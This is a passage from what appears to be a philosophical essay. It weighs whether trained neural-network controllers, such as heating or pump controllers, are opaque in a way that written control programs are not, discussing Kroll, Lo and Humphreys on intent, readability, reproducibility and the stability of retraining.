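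A learned controller can be harder to review than a written rule even when everyone has chosen well. Suppose the owner of the heating controller did all that Kroll asks, but none of her requirements or tests covered freezing mornings with high electricity prices. If the controller had been a written rule that closed the valve whenever the price was high, a reviewer could have noticed that the rule ignored the temperature without thinking of such a morning. With the network, someone has to think of such a morning or find it by testing. Kroll could answer that the owner chose a network when she might have used a readable formula. She is responsible for that choice, but it matters because the two differ technically. Kroll agrees that learned systems are generally hard to understand at the level of their mechanism, and recommends experiments and new data where that is a problem.

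Lo argues that knowledge is more evenly spread with a trained network than with conventional software. The maker's experts understand conventional code and outsiders mostly don't, but a network's weights are as obscure to the maker as to the customer. The training code is short and comes largely from standard libraries, so an outside auditor can concentrate on how the makers collected their data, how they configured the model and how well it predicts. That should be easier than auditing an enormous program. Publishing a program also doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. Lo cites research on OpenBSD, an operating system with public code, in which half of the oldest security flaws had survived for at least 2.6 years.

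Conventional control has good examples of this asymmetry, such as the compressor factory's proprietary controller and Toyota's throttle code.

But equal ignorance doesn't help an owner whose pipe has burst, who would rather have a supplier that understands the controller. The supplier and owner are also less equally ignorant than Lo suggests, because the supplier knows which versions failed, why it changed the reward and what the simulator leaves out. Lo mostly has online companies in mind, whose training code may well be simple. A plant simulator can be a large program, and the supplier has a commercial reason to keep it secret.

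Kroll and Lo write mostly about secrecy and neglect, which the test for a new kind of opacity assumes away. They may well be right that these cause most of the opacity people meet in practice, but that leaves open whether any opacity would remain without secrecy and neglect.

### The four claims under the test

The claim about intent was that every part of a written program has a reason and no weight does. An investigator with complete records would know why the engineers chose the reward, the data and the limits. She wouldn't know an engineer's reason for a weight of 0.7, because none exists. Humphreys defines opacity as a lack of knowledge, and nobody can lack knowledge of a reason that never existed. A rule becomes opaque when the memo recording its reason is lost. The missing reasons for weights are a real difference between the two controllers, and they mean that tracing can't expose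 unwanted behaviour, but they are not a kind of opacity.

Whether a learned controller is harder to understand by reading than a written rule depends on its size. With a spreadsheet, a reader can learn as much about the neural network that controls the pump as about the written rule. With a controller as large as one ACAS Xu network, she can prove many properties that she thinks to state, but she may not be able to explain what its units do. For anything much larger, the question is still open because nobody has compared a network and a program of similar size with similar effort.

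One reason to expect some difference to remain is that each line of a program has a defined meaning, so a reader can check the lines one by one. A researcher who labels a channel in a neural network "box moves right" can't be sure that the channel does nothing else. Overrides between rungs reduce the program's advantage, but a reader can still search for every rung that writes to the pump and know when the search is complete.

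With saved weights and a full log, an investigator can reproduce a failure exactly. To find out why training produced the fault, she can train many copies and see how often the data lead to it. For the network that started the pump at 84%, that would reveal the gap in the log. She would still have no short answer to why this copy settled on 84% when another settled on 81%. The record of the training run contains a complete answer, but it may be billions of steps long. When investigators did explain failures in written systems, the answer was short once they had it, as with the logic missing from the flight plan software. This difference remains, although investigators can usually prevent the next accident without a short answer.

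The claim about stability concerns what an engineer can know before she makes a change. She can't say which of a network's decisions will change when she retrains it. In a well-divided program, she can say which outputs a rule edit could affect, though in a tangled one she may know little more than she would about the network. She can compare the network's two versions after retraining, but even full records can't show her the result beforehand, so this difference also remains. She can still limit the effects of retraining in advance with a written rule, such as the fixed range for the starting level.
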